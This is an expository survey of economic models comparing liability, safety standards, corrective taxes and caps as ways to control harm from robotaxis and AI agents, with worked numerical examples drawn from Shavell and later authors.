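Standards are favoured over liability when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Under liability, a firm with $10 million has no financial reason to prevent the other $90 million of harm in a $100 million disaster. Standards are also favoured when the firm might never be sued, which Shavell says can happen when harm is hard to trace, appears only after many years, or is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi knows whom to sue, but a hospital that loses its records may never learn which of several AI agents deleted them, and a driver who sits for ten minutes behind a stalled fleet has a claim too small to bring.

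Shavell's model illustrates the first three considerations with numbers. Every injurer can lower the chance of an accident by spending more on care, but the harm an accident would do is spread evenly across injurers between $10,000 and $100,000. Each injurer knows the harm it might do, but the regulator knows only the distribution, so the best standard it can set requires everyone to spend $86.12, the right amount for the average harm of $55,000. Injurers who would do less harm than average then spend too much, and those who would do more spend too little. Under liability, injurers adjust their spending to the harm they might do, but they all spend too little if victims sometimes fail to sue.

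Liability alone does better than the uniform standard if injurers have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90 percent of the time, or if assets are $70,000 and victims sue 65 percent of the time. If assets are $60,000 and victims sue 50 percent of the time, the standard does better. In the first two cases, using both together is better still, with the standard lowered to $70 or $76. A $70 standard raises spending only among injurers who would do less than about $13,000 of harm, since the threat of a lawsuit already keeps the others above that level. In the third case, nobody would spend more than $86.12 for fear of a lawsuit, so the standard should stay at $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

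Shavell then assumes that the regulator knows something injurers don't. Part of the harm is now the same for all injurers, and only the regulator knows whether it is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. If injurers have assets of $80,000 and are sued in 90 percent of cases, the best standard to combine with liability is $0, $70 or $81 respectively. An agency that discovers a weakness in a sensor used by several fleets would be in a similar position. But the model assumes that the agency cannot tell firms what it knows. That is plausible for the long-term effects of a chemical, but much less so for a sensor fault, which an engineer can understand from a recall notice.

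### Checking care only after an accident

Shavell thinks liability has an inherent advantage over regulation in running costs, because courts have nothing to do until harm occurs. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) uses restaurants as an example. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a fire that does $100,000 of harm from 4 percent to 1 percent. Finding out whether a restaurant has one costs $500.

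Inspecting every restaurant for sprinklers costs $500 per restaurant. With a fine of $100,000 for not having them, a 2 percent chance of a random inspection is enough to make owners install them, and the average cost drops to $10. Under negligence, a court checks for sprinklers only after a fire. Owners install them because going without means a 4 percent chance of paying $100,000. With sprinklers, only 1 percent of restaurants have a fire, so checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant. Negligence is cheaper because skipping sprinklers raises an owner's chance of a check from 1 to 4 percent, whereas random inspections are equally likely with or without them.

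The comparison assumes that a court's check also costs $500. Shavell accepts that an accident may destroy the evidence, which would make checking harder. If each lawsuit cost $100,000, a negligence rule would cost an average of $1,000 per restaurant, twice as much as inspecting them all.

Autonomous systems also weaken the argument because one review of a software release covers every machine that runs it, whereas an inspector has to visit each restaurant separately. A $1 million review comes to $1,000 a car in a fleet of 1,000, and to $10 a copy for an AI agent with 100,000 installations. Checking in advance is cheapest per copy for the systems with the most copies, if the review can find the dangerous faults.

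### A tax that charges every street the same

A tax does not depend on victims coming forward, but the state can vary the rate only with what it observes. Shavell (2010) gives the example of oil tankers in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*. The expected harm from a voyage depends on the strength of the hull and on how much fishing and tourism a spill would damage. Shavell assumes that building many such facts into a tax would be impractical, so the state taxes only the amount of oil carried, at the same rate for safe and dangerous tankers.

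Suppose a robotaxi firm's expected harm is 5 cents a mile on quiet roads and 25 cents a mile on crowded streets. The state can observe how many miles the cars drive but not where, so it taxes every mile at 15 cents. If a quiet mile is worth 10 cents to the firm after running costs, the firm should drive it, because it does only 5 cents of harm, but the tax makes it unprofitable. If a crowded mile is worth 20 cents, the firm should not drive it, because it does 25 cents of harm, but it is still profitable after the tax, so the firm drives it.

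To add up the losses, assume that the firm could drive up to 40,000 miles a day on each type of street, and that the values of those miles are spread evenly between 0 and 40 cents each. The ideal is then 35,000 miles a day on quiet streets and 15,000 on crowded ones.

| Rule | Firm pays per quiet mile | Firm pays per crowded mile | Quiet miles | Crowded miles | Daily loss compared with the ideal |
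|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | $3,250 |
| Flat tax of 15 cents | 15 | 15 | 25,000 | 25,000 | $1,000 |
| Liability, 60% of harm paid for | 3 | 15 | 37,000 | 25,000 | $520 |
| Same liability plus a tax of 6 cents | 9 | 21 | 31,000 | 19,000 | $160 |
| Liability, all harm paid for | 5 | 25 | 35,000 | 15,000 | 0 |

The flat tax produces the right total of 50,000 miles, but 10,000 of them are driven on crowded streets when they should be on quiet ones. Half of the $1,000 loss comes from worthwhile trips on quiet streets that the tax discourages, and the other half comes from trips on crowded streets that aren't worth making but still take place.

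If liability replaces the tax and the firm pays for only 60 percent of the harm, it expects to pay 3 cents a mile on a quiet road and 15 cents a mile in a crowded street. In crowded streets it still drives 10,000 miles too many, as it did under the tax. On quiet roads it drives the 10,000 worthwhile miles that the tax had prevented, plus 2,000 that are worth slightly less than the harm they cause. The loss falls to $520. Liability does better than the tax here as long as the firm pays for more than about 45 percent of the harm. Shavell proves that there is always such a threshold, and that the tax does better if expected harm varies little enough from one injurer to another.

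The best policy in Shavell's model is to impose full liability and use a tax to cover the expected harm that the firm escapes paying for. In the example, the firm escapes paying for 40 percent of an average harm of 15 cents, so the tax should be 6 cents, which leaves a loss of $160. Reducing damages and raising the tax would be worse, because only damages vary with the danger of the street. If courts awarded only half of the damages and the tax rose to 10.5 cents to compensate, the loss would go back up to $490.

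Courts could also raise damages. If the missing 40 percent is due to victims who do not sue, making the firm pay 1.67 times the harm in the cases that reach court would lead it to choose the ideal mileage without a tax. Shavell leaves this out of his main analysis, noting that the higher damages could exceed the injurer's assets.

Higher damages also encourage care, which the 6-cent tax does not. In Shavell's second model, all injurers are identical but can take precautions that the tax ignores. Suppose the robotaxi firm can drive more slowly in crowded streets at a cost of 4 cents a mile, which reduces expected harm there from 25 cents a mile to 15. A tax on miles alone gives the firm no reason to do this, but if the firm pays for 60 percent of the harm, slowing down saves it 6 cents in expected damages, so it slows down. If slowing down costs 7 cents, however, the firm does not do it, even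 though it would prevent 10 cents of harm. The shortfall tax can then correct the number of miles but not the speed. A safety standard could correct the speed if an official knew about the precaution.

The division into quiet and crowded streets overstates the tax's disadvantage for a real robotaxi fleet. The cars record where they are, so a state with those records could charge 5 cents on one type of street and 25 on the other, which would eliminate the loss. Other facts are harder to put into a tax, such as how well a new software version recognises cyclists at dusk, or how quickly remote staff respond when a car is stuck. Under liability, what the firm pays depends on these facts even if the state doesn't know them. But the firm has to know them to act on them in advance. Shavell's comparison of liability with a tax assumes that injurers know their own expected harm, but a company that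 has just released new software may not.

Shavell conjectures that a tax may be better than liability for air and water pollution, because a unit of a pollutant does similar harm whoever releases it and victims can seldom prove where it came from. He expects liability to be better for most other accidents. In the longer *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution to the Problem* (2011), he suggests that this helps explain why governments rarely tax sources of harm other than pollution. Robotaxi collisions seem better suited to liability, since the danger varies from street to street and the victim can usually identify the car. Delays caused by a stalled fleet are more like pollution. Either a tax or liability could suit damage by AI agents, depending on whether victims can find out which agent was responsible.

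### What someone has to verify under each rule

The five instruments require different facts, and a fact that is easy to establish for a car may be hard to establish for an AI agent.

| Rule | What someone must verify | Robotaxi | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Harm, and that the system caused it | Usually clear from injuries and crash recordings | Depends on access logs; several agents and people may have used the same account |
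| Negligence | Harm, cause, and whether care was adequate | Also requires the firm's design and test records | Also requires a judgement about what testing and permissions were reasonable |
| Safety standard | The required precaution or performance | Inspection and tests, sometimes the firm's own certificate | Tests, which may not resemble the customer's computers |
| Corrective tax | Amount of activity and its average risk | Miles are easy to count, harm per mile is not | Neither has an obvious measure |
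| Quantity limit | That activity stays under the ceiling | A count of cars or miles | A count of copies or tasks |

Strict liability requires the least information, because it concerns a single past event. It can still be hard to apply when, for example, a human driver runs into the back of a robotaxi that has braked suddenly. Both vehicles were necessary for the crash, so the court needs a rule for dividing the loss. In a negligence case, the court may also have to decide whether a company should have caught a fault in millions of lines of software, and it will rely on experts and on records the company wrote.

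A safety standard that only requires a certain sensor is easy to check. A performance standard is more closely tied to safety but harder to check. Setting a tax requires an estimate of average risk, which for deaths and other rare harms takes data from many miles of driving. A regulator can enforce a quantity limit without estimating risk, but the limit may still be set at the wrong level.

### Limits that a passer-by can enforce

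Economists have also defended quantity limits by arguing that violations are easier to detect. If a town bans liquor sales on Sundays, anyone who walks past an open shop can report it. If the town instead taxes Sunday sales more heavily, the shop can record them as Saturday's, and an inspector has to examine the accounts to prove otherwise. The ban prevents some sales that would have been worth more than the harm they caused, but the town may fail to collect the tax.

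Suppose half of the companies that want to run driverless cars in a city would gain 12 each, the other half would gain 4 each, and every company that operates would do harm of 10. If they all operate, society loses an average of 2 per company. A tax of 10 keeps out the companies that would gain only 4, so society gains an average of 1 per company, counting those kept out. A ban keeps out every company, so society gains nothing. The tax is therefore the best of the three options if somebody enforces it.

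Suppose an enforcer, who could be an official or an angry neighbour, gets 5 from winning a case and spends 3 on proving it in court. Noticing a breach of the ban costs nothing, so the enforcer gains 2 by bringing a case, and companies obey the ban. Under the tax, finding out that a company has not paid costs another 4, so the enforcer would spend 7 to get 5. Nobody investigates, every company operates without paying, and society loses 2 per company. The ban does better than the tax here. The city could offer enforcers a larger reward, but this would also encourage false cases.

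Connected vehicles can lower the cost of finding violations. A robotaxi records the time and place of every mile it drives, so an official with access to those records could find missing miles in minutes. If that cut the cost of detection in the model from 4 to 0.2, enforcers would investigate. About one in ten of the companies still operating would cheat, but their expected fine would equal the tax, so companies that gain only 4 from operating would still choose not to operate. Society would then get the gain of 1 that the tax was meant to produce.

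A tax per mile depends on the state getting honest records. The company owns the cars and writes the software that counts the miles, and it saves tax on each mile it leaves out. An official could compare the reported mileage with fares, electricity use or roadside cameras. This is probably much easier than checking a shopkeeper's books, because many separate systems record each trip.

Violations of a ban are much easier to detect than violations of a cap. If a city bans driverless cars, seeing one on the street is enough to show that a company has broken the ban. If the city allows 500, a passer-by who sees one cannot tell whether there are more than 500, so enforcing the cap requires the same records as the tax. A ban on driverless cars near schools between eight and nine in the morning is easy for parents to enforce. Even a ban is hard to enforce by sight for privately owned cars that a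 person or a computer can drive, because a passer-by cannot tell whether the person in the driver's seat is driving.

Bystanders can see little of what AI agents do. A company that runs every copy of its agent on its own servers can count tasks as accurately as a robotaxi firm counts miles. If customers run copies on their own machines, the state can hardly count those copies to enforce a cap or charge a tax, so a cap has no obvious advantage over a tax in that case.

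### Firms that cannot tell what a court will require

Negligence has a further problem when a technology is new, because a firm must choose its level of care before it knows what a court will consider adequate. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that this uncertainty can make negligence work badly even if victims always sue and firms can always pay, and that a safety standard can sometimes correct this problem.

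In their model, a firm spends *C(x)* on a level of care *x*, which leaves expected harm of *A(x)*. The firm believes that the court's requirement will turn out to be higher than *x* with probability *R(x)*, in which case it pays for the harm. It therefore minimises

*C(x) + A(x)R(x).*

By taking a little more care, the firm reduces both the harm it may have to pay for and the chance that the court will find it careless. Society gains only from the reduction in harm. The firm values that reduction at less than its full worth, because it may not have to pay for the harm, but it also values the lower chance of losing in court. It can therefore take too much care or too little.

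Suppose the best amount for society is for a robotaxi firm to spend 6 cents a mile on care. At that level, expected harm is 2 cents a mile, and extra care prevents harm at a rate of 1 cent for each cent spent. If the firm thinks the court's requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 cents, it expects to lose half of all cases when it spends 6. The reduction in harm therefore saves it only 0.5 cents for each extra cent of care. Each extra cent also lowers its chance of losing by one-twelfth, which saves it 2 × 1/12, or about 0.17 cents. The total saving is about 0.67 cents for each extra cent of care, so the firm spends less than 6. If every 2 cents of care divides expected harm by about 2.7, the firm spends about 5.3 cents a mile.

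If the firm is nearly sure of the requirement and expects it to be between 5 and 7, the result reverses. The reduction in harm is still worth 0.5, but each extra cent now lowers the chance of losing by one-half, which is worth 2 × 1/2 = 1. The total is 1.5, and the firm spends about 6.5.

If the regulator adds a safety standard of 4 cents to the case with wide uncertainty, the firm expects courts to require between 4 and 12 cents of care, because Kolstad and his co-authors assume that no court will accept less care than the regulator requires. At 6 cents of care, the firm expects to lose three-quarters of cases, and each extra cent lowers that chance by one-eighth. The two benefits of spending another cent are worth 0.75 and 0.25 cents, which together equal the cent spent, so the firm stops at 6. The standard works even though the firm would never choose to spend as little as 4, because it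 rules out the possibility that a court would accept very little care. A standard of 6 would be too high, because the firm would then spend about 6.5 to reduce its chance of losing in court.

When the firm is already nearly sure of the requirement, a standard only makes things worse. If the firm expects the requirement to be between 5 and 7, a standard of 6 would push the firm up to 7. In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and ordinary car accidents as an example of little. Robotaxis may involve both. Courts have long experience with drivers who run red lights, but little with deciding how many simulated miles a software update needs before release. The uncertainty about AI agents is closer to that of genetic engineering in the 1980s.

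A regulator would find it hard to use the result precisely, because the figure of 4 in the example depends on the firm's beliefs about future court decisions, and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. The proof also had a gap. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in their comment *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, pointed out that the harm in the cases a firm loses may differ from average harm, because a court may demand more care when the danger turns out to be greater. They showed that the argument holds if damages equal the harm expected in advance and the chance of an accident does not depend on what the court later learns.

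Like Shavell in 1983, Kolstad and his co-authors advise that a standard should usually be lower when firms also face liability, but for a different reason. In Shavell's model, injurers take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* adds another reason to combine the two, because negligence alone gives poor results when victims can affect their own exposure to danger and money only partly makes up for death or serious injury.

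This assumes that a firm can meet the standard and still lose in court. Shavell thinks that is right, because it would cost regulators too much to check as many aspects of a firm's conduct as a court can examine after an accident. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, partly disagree. They argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of lawsuits discourages firms from entering a market and innovating. If the activity is worth more to society than to the firms, they argue, a firm that meets a good safety standard should sometimes pay lower damages or none.

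The disagreement depends on whether liability stops firms from doing things that are worth doing. In the example with a standard of 4 cents, the firm spends 6 cents a mile on care and expects to pay 1.5 in damages, for a total of 7.5. The driving costs society 8 cents in care and harm, so the firm pays slightly too little, and liability does not deter it from driving any worthwhile miles. But suppose robotaxis also prevented crashes that human drivers would have caused, saving other road users 3 cents of harm a mile. The net cost to society would be 5 cents, and a firm paying 7.5 would turn down some miles that were worth driving. Exempting it from damages would lower its cost to the 4 cents of care that the standard requires, since it would have no reason to spend more, but expected harm would rise from 2 cents a mile to about 5.4.

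## Models of liability for driverless vehicles and AI products

In the liability models described so far, the injurer and the victim are different parties. When two driverless cars collide, each owner is a victim and has also contributed to the accident by having a car on the road. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2020) argues that ordinary strict liability does almost nothing to prevent accidents in this case, and that the damages should go to the state.

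### Two driverless cars collide

In Shavell's model, every car drives itself, every accident involves two cars, and each side loses $25,000, so an accident costs society $50,000. The number of accidents depends on how safe the cars are and how often they come close enough to collide, which rises with the mileage of each. In the 2019 working-paper version, person A travels 10,000 miles a year and person B travels 15,000. They have 50 such encounters a year, each with a 0.3 percent chance of a crash, so they have an average of 0.15 accidents a year. Shavell says real figures would be much lower.

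A's car costs $30,000. A safer car for $31,000 would lower the chance of a crash to 0.25 percent and prevent 0.025 accidents, saving A and B together 0.025 × $50,000 = $1,250. The extra $1,000 is therefore worth spending. But if nobody is liable, A bears only A's own losses and would save only $625, so A keeps the cheaper car. A also travels too much. Another 1,000 miles would cause 0.015 more accidents, which would cost A and B $750 together but A only $375, so A will travel those miles even if they are worth only $500 to A.

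In symbols, let *y* be A's miles, *b(y)* their benefit, *x* the cost of A's car, and *h* the loss to each side in a crash. Other people travel *ŷ* miles in cars that cost *x̂*, the chance of a crash in an encounter is *q(x, x̂)*, and *k* is a constant that converts mileage into encounters. With no liability, A chooses *x* and *y* to maximise

*b(y) − x − kyŷq(x, x̂)h.*

The best choice for society maximises the same expression with 2*h* in place of *h*, because whenever A loses *h* in a crash, somebody else also loses *h*.

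Suppose the law now makes owners strictly liable for each other's losses. If a crash causes A and B losses of $25,000 each, each pays the other $25,000. B's payment covers A's own loss, but A still has to pay B. A therefore loses $25,000 per accident, as with no liability, and makes the same choices. If one side loses $25,000 and the other $20,000, strict liability swaps the two losses, and neither side bears the full $45,000.

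Many legal scholars want manufacturers to be strictly liable instead. A's manufacturer would then pay B and recover the money by charging A a fee of 0.015 × $25,000 = $375 for every 1,000 miles. B's manufacturer would compensate A. A again faces a cost of $25,000 per accident, this time through the fee. A manufacturer that pays for crashes builds no safer a car than one that doesn't. Shavell explains that without liability, buyers bear their own losses and will pay more for a car that avoids them, which puts the same pressure on the manufacturer as damages would.

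The explanation assumes that buyers know how safe each car is. Shavell thinks this is reasonable for cars that sell in large numbers and undergo independent testing. The assumption is less convincing for software that changes several times a year. Suppose a software improvement costs $500 per car and prevents the same 0.025 accidents, but buyers cannot detect it. Without liability, the manufacturer cannot charge more for the improvement and leaves it out. Under strict liability, the manufacturer saves $625 in damages per car and includes it. When buyers know little, ordinary manufacturer liability is therefore more useful than Shavell's model implies.

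### Damages paid to the state

Under Shavell's rule, A pays the state for B's loss, and B pays the state for A's. Nobody compensates A, so A bears $25,000 in losses, in addition to paying the state $25,000. The safer car now saves A $1,250, and 1,000 more miles cost A $750, the same amounts that society saves and loses. The result is the same if the manufacturers pay the state, because A then pays the $375 fee and still bears A's own losses.

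A and B together bear $100,000 for an accident that does $50,000 of harm. This does not make them too cautious, because they are strangers who choose their cars and trips separately, and each should weigh all the harm a choice might cause. Shavell accepts that two people who made these choices together would spend too much on safety and travel too little.

That exception is important for robotaxis because one company may own both cars in a collision. If the company also has to compensate its passengers, it already bears all the losses. Paying the state another $50,000 would make it act as if the losses were twice as large as they were, so the rule would have to exclude such collisions.

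Payments to the state work as a corrective tax that is due when harm occurs. A's expected payment for 1,000 miles is $375 in the cheaper car and $312.50 in the safer one, each equal to the expected harm to other people. As with ordinary strict liability, the state does not have to estimate these figures in advance. Manufacturers and insurers estimate them to set their fees and premiums.

### Rules based on fault

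Under a fault rule, a manufacturer pays for harm to the other car only if its own car is less safe than it should be. Suppose the law requires the $31,000 car. If A buys the $30,000 car, A pays $3,750 in fees over 10,000 miles to cover the manufacturer's liability and bears $3,750 of A's own losses, for a total of $7,500. If A buys the safer car, the manufacturer owes nothing and charges no fee. A then pays $1,000 more for the car and bears losses of $3,125, for a total of $4,125, so A buys the safer car.

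A still travels too much, because another 1,000 miles in the safer car costs A $312.50 but costs society $625. Shavell adds that if the right level of safety depends on mileage, people could in principle travel too little under a fault rule.

The fault rule does not even improve safety if the manufacturer must compensate its own buyer instead of the other side. A then pays $3,750 in fees for the cheaper car but expects to get $3,750 back in compensation. Including A's own losses, the cheaper car costs $33,750 and the safer one $34,125, so A buys the cheaper one. Shavell regards this as a model of product liability, although real product liability can also cover harm to third parties.

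| Rule | A's saving from the safer car | Does A spend $1,000 on it? | A's cost of 1,000 more miles | Society's cost of those miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $625 | No | $375 | $750 |
| Strict liability to victims | $625 | No | $375 | $750 |
| Fault liability to the buyer | $625 | No | $375 | $750 |
| Fault liability to the other side | $4,375 | Yes | $312.50 | $625 |
| Strict liability to the state | $1,250 | Yes | $625 | $625 |

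### Compensation and hidden accidents

Under Shavell's rule, victims rely on first-party insurance, which covers the buyer's own losses. He argues that this compensates people more cheaply than lawsuits do. Owners could also insure themselves against payments to the state. Neither kind of insurance weakens the incentives in the model, because insurers can observe mileage and the car's safety.

Some victims will have no insurance, so a manufacturer could instead pay $25,000 to its own passenger and another $25,000 to the state. It would charge the passenger $750 per 1,000 miles, so the passenger would still face the full cost of accidents but would receive compensation. This combined rule also works better if buyers cannot judge safety. Under Shavell's version, the manufacturer itself pays only $25,000 per accident, so it would leave out a hidden improvement that cost $900 and prevented $1,250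 of harm. It would include the improvement under the combined rule because it would pay $50,000 per accident.

Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* proposes a rival plan in which levies on manufacturers finance a national fund that compensates people for bodily injuries. The effect on safety would depend on how the fund set the levies. If each manufacturer paid only for the injuries its cars caused to people in other cars, the plan would have the same weakness that Shavell finds in ordinary manufacturer liability. To correct this, each manufacturer in a two-car collision would have to pay for all the injuries, so the fund would collect twice what it paid out.

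Concealment is a more serious problem. A and B would save $50,000 between them by not reporting their accident. A modest reward for reporting would not help, because a person who collected $5,000 for reporting a crash would owe the state $25,000. Shavell expects driverless cars to record every accident electronically, and says the state would have to make reporting compulsory. However, manufacturers may control those records, and one version of the rule makes them pay. The state would need other evidence, such as repair bills and hospital records. Shavell doubts that the rule is worth adopting for accidents that leave no electronic record.

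### Pedestrians and human drivers

The case for paying the state is much weaker when a driverless car hits a pedestrian. Suppose a robotaxi injures a child, causing $100,000 of harm, and sustains $1,000 of damage. Under ordinary strict liability, the company pays the family $100,000 and repairs its car, so it already bears the whole cost of the accident. Paying the state instead would not make the company any more careful, and would leave the family without compensation. If the rule applied to both sides, the family would also have to pay the state $1,000 for the damage to the car.

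Shavell argues that the rule would give everyone, including a pedestrian deciding how much to walk, the right incentives in any kind of accident. But he accepts that the gain may be small when one side suffers most of the harm. In those cases, strict liability can work fairly well if the injurer has a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to careless victims.

The rule can also apply to human drivers. They would pay the state for other people's losses, which would give them reason to drive carefully and to limit how much they drive. If human drivers stayed under a fault rule while owners of driverless cars paid the state, the human drivers would take enough care but drive too many miles.

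The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner questions the whole approach in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*. He traces the idea to a 1990 article by Jörg Finsinger and Mark Pauly, who proposed that both parties to an accident should be liable for the full loss. He thinks lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. He also points out that compensating the victim is the basic feature of liability law, so if Shavell is right, the law has developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years.

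Concealment suggests an answer to Wagner's historical point. Until recently, courts relied on victims to bring cases, and victims would have had no reason to sue under a rule that paid the state instead of them. Shavell's explanation is that nobody had proposed the rule for driverless cars because it departs so far from existing law. He adds that the end of human driving leads people to reconsider that law.

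The economists Herbert Dawid and Gerd Muehlheusser point out another difficulty, that a manufacturer has to develop a car before selling it. In their model, stricter liability makes driverless cars less safe at any given time, and if liability is strict enough, the manufacturer abandons the project. They find that direct safety regulation leads to safer cars than strict liability does in the short and medium term. In Shavell's model, manufacturers can make a car safer at once by spending more on it, and they sell at cost in a competitive market. His model may therefore describe a mature industry better than one in which a few firms are still developing their software.

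### Mixed traffic

*Automatorts* (Talley 2019), a preliminary draft, models the decades in which driverless cars will share the roads with human drivers. Human drivers decide from moment to moment how careful to be, while people who use a driverless car depend on its designers' earlier decisions about which situations the software should be able to handle. In the model, the car performs flawlessly in those situations and erratically in all others.

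Talley concludes that a court should judge the car's design, since it makes little sense to ask whether software was careful at the moment of the crash. For example, the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had one lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, while Uber's earlier test cars had seven. A court could ask whether the other six would have been worth their cost.

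In Talley's model, strict liability without a defence does badly because human drivers and pedestrians take too little care if they can always recover their losses. Making the manufacturer of the driverless car liable for negligent design can lead everyone to take the right precautions, as can making it strictly liable with a defence that the victim was careless. Human road users must take due care in both cases.

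Combining strict liability for driverless cars with negligence for human drivers, however, discourages people from switching to driverless cars. Suppose a careful human driver spends 5 cents a mile on care and still does 6 cents of harm, while a driverless car costs 4 cents a mile to make safe and does 3 cents of harm. The driverless car costs society less, at 7 cents a mile instead of 11. But the human driver pays only 5 cents because he is not negligent, while the user of the driverless car pays all 7 through its price. If negligence applied to both, the human driver would pay 5 cents and the user of the driverless car 4, so people would choose the driverless car.

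*Liability for Robots* proposes a mixture of negligence and strict liability in which the manufacturer pays if neither the operator nor the victim was negligent. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep improving a product that already meets the legal standard. But paying damages for blameless accidents raises the product's price, while careful human drivers still pay nothing for the accidents they cause.

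Talley also asks how careful pedestrians should be around a car they can recognise as driverless. They might reasonably rely on it to stop, or they might need to allow for the chance that it will fail in an unfamiliar situation. He finds that the right standard of care could be higher or lower than around human drivers, depending on the circumstances. Ezra Friedman and Talley developed the model further in a draft later in 2019. According to Shavell, the draft concentrates on whether pedestrians and cyclists can tell that a vehicle is driverless.

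### Choosing how much to leave to the software

Manufacturers also decide how much of a task their software performs and how much the user still does. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) studies this choice for products such as partly self-driving cars. Mistakes by the software or the user can harm third parties. The software may also create a small risk of harm so large that making the firm pay for all of it is impractical. The main result is that damages for ordinary accidents should sometimes exceed the actual harm.

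Suppose, as a simplified example, that a manufacturer chooses what percentage of the driving to leave to software. The value of each additional percentage point falls steadily from $20 per car at zero to nothing at 100. Each point causes $4 of expected harm in ordinary accidents and another $4 from a failure of the whole fleet, for which the firm would never pay. If damages equal the harm in ordinary accidents, the firm pays $4 a point and stops at 80 percent. It should stop at 60 percent, where another point is worth $8, the total expected harm it causes. If courts award twice the harm in ordinary accidents, the firm pays $8 a point and stops at 60 percent.

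Doubling the damages also corrects the incentive to do research, as long as the research reduces both risks in the same proportion. Halving both risks would save society $4 a point, and would save the firm the same amount in damages. A tax of $4 a point on driving by software would also lead the firm to reduce that driving to 60 percent, but halving the risks would then save the firm only $2 a point.

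Chen and Hua find that higher damages can be worthwhile even if they reduce research. In the example, suppose the risk of a fleet-wide failure costs $8 a point instead of $4. The right damages are then three times the ordinary harm, and the firm leaves 40 percent of the driving to software, compared with 50 percent at 2.5 times the harm. The higher damages are better overall, even though the software does less of the driving and research that cut both risks by a tenth would therefore be worth only $48 per car to the firm, instead of about $50.

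High damages for ordinary accidents do not encourage research that reduces only the extreme risk. In the original example, a system that prevents one bad update from reaching every car at once might halve the chance of a fleet-wide failure, which would save society $2 a point. It would not reduce ordinary accidents, so it would save the firm nothing in damages. Raising damages further would make the firm leave less of the driving to software but would still give it no reason to build the system. In the version that the *Economic Journal* published in 2026, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better in this case. For example, a regulator could require the firm to release updates to a few cars at a time, provided the regulator knew that this would work.

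The higher damages should apply only to harm caused by the software. Hua (2024), in a seminar summary of the paper, notes that the best liability differs between AI and human users even if they cause the same loss. In the example, a human driver who dents a car should pay for the dent, because one driver's mistake can't disable a fleet. The manufacturer should pay twice as much for an identical dent. To choose that multiple, a court or legislature would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that may never have happened.

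### Developers and the people who use their systems

When a professional relies on bad advice from an AI system, either the professional or the system's developer could be held liable for the harm. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares these two options. In its model, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer chooses between a safe course and a risky one that may harm a client. The AI system recommends one of them, but it sometimes hallucinates, meaning that its advice rests on false information and is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the advice, though the check may miss a hallucination. The developer can invest in accuracy, but the expert cannot see how much it invests.

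Suppose a trial is worth $10,000 to a lawyer but costs the client $40,000 if the case is weak, and half of such cases are weak. One in five of the system's recommendations to go to trial is hallucinated and therefore worthless. Following a worthless recommendation loses $10,000 on average, because the lawyer gains $10,000 and the client loses an average of $20,000. A check that always caught hallucinations would therefore be worth one-fifth of $10,000, or $2,000, per recommendation. If the check costs $1,000, the lawyer should do it.

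A lawyer who is liable for the harm will check an AI system's advice. If the developer is liable, the lawyer has no financial reason to check and may use the system partly to shift the blame. Concern for reputation can change this behaviour, sometimes for the worse. De Chiara and colleagues find that some experts will avoid a useful system when the developer is liable, because they expect that they won't check its advice and that a bad result would damage their reputation.

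Making the expert liable leaves the developer with no reason to improve accuracy, since customers cannot see the improvement and won't pay for it. The choice of who should be liable therefore depends on whether the expert's check is worth its cost. If the system in the example hallucinated only 4 percent of the time, the check would be worth $400, less than it costs. Liability should then move to the developer, which could still make the system more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change in this way as the technology improves.

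Improvements can also lead to worse outcomes in the model. A more accurate system may lead experts to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile, and experts who become better at catching errors may lead the developer to invest too little in preventing them.

The difference from Shavell's model arises because his buyers can see how safe a car is, so it does not matter whether the law charges them or the manufacturer. De Chiara and colleagues note that Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier had earlier found that making only users liable works if users can pay and can see what the manufacturer has spent on safety. A company that buys an AI agent to maintain its servers usually cannot see how thoroughly the developer tested it, which is a reason to make the developer liable for at least part of the harm to outsiders.

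The model fits agents that ask a person to approve each important action better than it fits agents that act alone. When approval is required, the law could make the developer liable only if the user had checked the agent's proposal. De Chiara and colleagues find that, under such a rule, the user alone should be liable in few cases, mainly those where reputation has little influence on the user. But a court would have to determine whether the user had really checked, and a log that shows only a click on "approve" would not be enough evidence.

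## Theory and proposals for harms larger than the developer can pay

Damages influence a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a harm would bankrupt both the developer of an AI agent and the firm that uses it, it makes little difference which one a court holds liable. Economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full judgment against it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how potential injurers behave when their assets are smaller than the harm they might do, and noted that both firms and individuals can be judgment-proof.

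### A $1 billion firm and a $10 billion harm

Suppose an AI developer with $1 billion in assets runs a system that has a 2 percent chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage to outsiders. For $30 million a year, it could isolate the system better and cut the chance to 1 percent. This would reduce the expected damage by 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, so the precaution is worth its cost to society. But under strict liability the firm can lose no more than its $1 billion, so the precaution saves it only 1 percent of that, or $10 million a year, and the firm does not take it. The firm would need $3 billion in assets for the precaution to save it as much as it costs.

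The firm is also too willing to run the system at all. Even with the precaution, the system costs society $130 million a year in care and expected harm. A firm that expects to earn $80 million a year from it will still run it, because the firm counts only a 2 percent chance of losing $1 billion.

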